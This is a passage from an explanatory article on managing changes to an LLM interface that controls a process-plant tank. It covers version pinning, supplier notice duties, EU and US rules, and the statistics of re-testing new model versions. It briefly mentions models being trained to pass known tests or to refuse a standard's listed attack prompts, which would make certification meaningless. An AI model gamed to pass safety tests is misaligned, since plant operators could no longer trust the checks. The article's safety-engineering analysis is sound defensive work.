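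| Somebody alters the prompt or tools | The LLM gains control of the outlet pump | Tests with the old setup; for a new tool, the hazard analysis too | Tests of the trip, if the new tool cannot affect it |
| The plant changes | A larger pump fills the tank twice as fast | The calculation that the trip can act in time | Some tests of how the LLM interprets requests |
| Data or habits drift | The level sensor starts to read low | Evidence that test conditions resemble real ones | Records of the model version and configuration |

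The last two changes can make the system less safe even if the model stays the same. Suppose the controller's level sensor drifts until it reads three percentage points low. At a true level of 92 per cent, the level check receives 89 and lets an "open" command through. The LLM, the check and their test results are unchanged, but the plant now depends on the float switch more often than assumed in the safety case. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that changes to a production process can affect a model's performance.

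### What management of change demands

Process plants already control changes through a procedure called management of change. US rules require sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals to have this procedure in writing. Before making a change, the plant must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. The plant must also train the affected staff before they start using the changed equipment.

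The US rules exempt a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the old one's specification. But a plant should treat a new version of an LLM as a change, even if it has the same name and connects in the same way, because no specification determines how both versions will respond to every wording of a request.

For the tank, the engineers would check which of the four subclaims the change affects. A new model version affects the demand rate, so they would repeat the tests of dangerous requests. It should not affect the trip's hardware, so the failure records remain valid. Giving the LLM control of the outlet pump is a bigger change, because the pump may create hazards that the original workshop did not cover. The engineers would have to repeat the workshop to find out what to test.

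### What the companies have to tell each other

The plant operator can manage only the changes it knows about. One company may provide the LLM, another may build the chat interface around it, and the plant operator runs the resulting system. Each has information that the others need.

The model provider should give the integrator an exact version identifier, notice of updates, a retirement date and the results of any tests on which the new version did worse. The integrator should pass this on to the plant, together with the system prompt, the list of tools and the conditions under which it tested the interface, for example that the level reading is never more than two seconds old. The plant should report near misses, new equipment and requests that the interface misinterpreted to the integrator, which may otherwise go on testing phrases that operators no longer use.

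The EU's AI Act supports some of this. Providers of general-purpose models must give documentation to the companies that build on them. The provider of a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. A plant that substantially modifies a high-risk interface, which could include adding tools to it, takes on the legal duties of a provider.

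Developers' public safety reports are a poor substitute for direct notice. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and revises them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with catastrophic and systemic risks, so a small change in how a model interprets "start filling the tank" would probably not lead to a revision.

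### Pinning, planned changes and re-testing

Version pinning means continuing to use one exact version of a model. Test results then stay relevant for longer, and an engineer investigating a wrong command can try to reproduce it. But if the model runs in the provider's cloud, the provider decides when to retire it and may change the filters or software around it in the meantime. A plant that runs its own copy avoids this, though it still has to deal with new attacks and changes in the plant.

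A pre-agreed change plan sets out which changes the vendor may make without a full reassessment, which tests each change must pass and what happens if it fails. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts such plans for AI in medical devices. The AI Act also allows for them, because a change the provider planned for in the initial conformity assessment does not count as a substantial modification. For the tank, a plan might allow a new model version once it has passed a fixed number of tests, but require a new hazard analysis before the LLM gains another tool.

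The number of tests in the plan matters, because every update gives a bad version another chance to pass. Suppose a version wrongly opens the valve on one dangerous request in ten. It has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 29 tests without a failure. If the vendor delivered 12 versions as bad as this in a year, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − (1 − 0.9²⁹)¹² ≈ 0.44

With 100 tests for each version, the chance over the year falls to about 0.03 per cent. At one second each, 100 tests take less than two minutes. Some of the tests should be new each time, because a vendor that knows them in advance could train the model to pass them.

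So few tests are enough only because the plant has a separate trip. Without it, each new version would need about 60,000.

Triggers for re-testing help with changes that nobody planned or announced. Every night, the plant could send the same set of requests to a copy of the interface with no connection to the valve, and compare the answers with the previous night's. If an unannounced update changes the answers to 2 per cent of requests, a random set of 50 requests has a 64 per cent chance of revealing it, and a set of 200 has a 98 per cent chance. If the LLM's answers to the same request normally vary from run to run, the engineers have to compare how often each answer occurs instead, which takes more runs.

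Other triggers could be a near miss, a recalibrated sensor or a warning from another plant. Each trigger needs a planned action. For example, operators could go back to the ordinary fill button until the interface passes its tests again.

Pinning is probably the best starting point for the solvent tank, because filling a tank does not require the newest model. The plant would still need a change plan for when the provider retires the pinned version, and nightly checks in case the provider changes something without notice.

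### Standards move more slowly than models

Part 3 of TS 22440, the planned specification for AI and functional safety, was still a committee draft in April 2026, 23 months after ISO/IEC registered Part 1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model stayed in the lead for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the leading model would change about 14 times in 23 months.

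The comparison exaggerates the problem for a plant that pins its model, because the plant can ignore most of those releases. Some requirements also stay useful when the leading model changes. Neither a rule that the trip must have its own sensor and valve nor a duty to tell the plant before an update depends on how the LLM works.

Requirements that describe what models can do, or how to attack them, go out of date much sooner. If a standard lists 50 attack prompts, developers can train their models to refuse all 50 before the next edition appears. The plant's certificate would still be valid under the current edition, but the test behind it would no longer distinguish a robust interface from a weak one.
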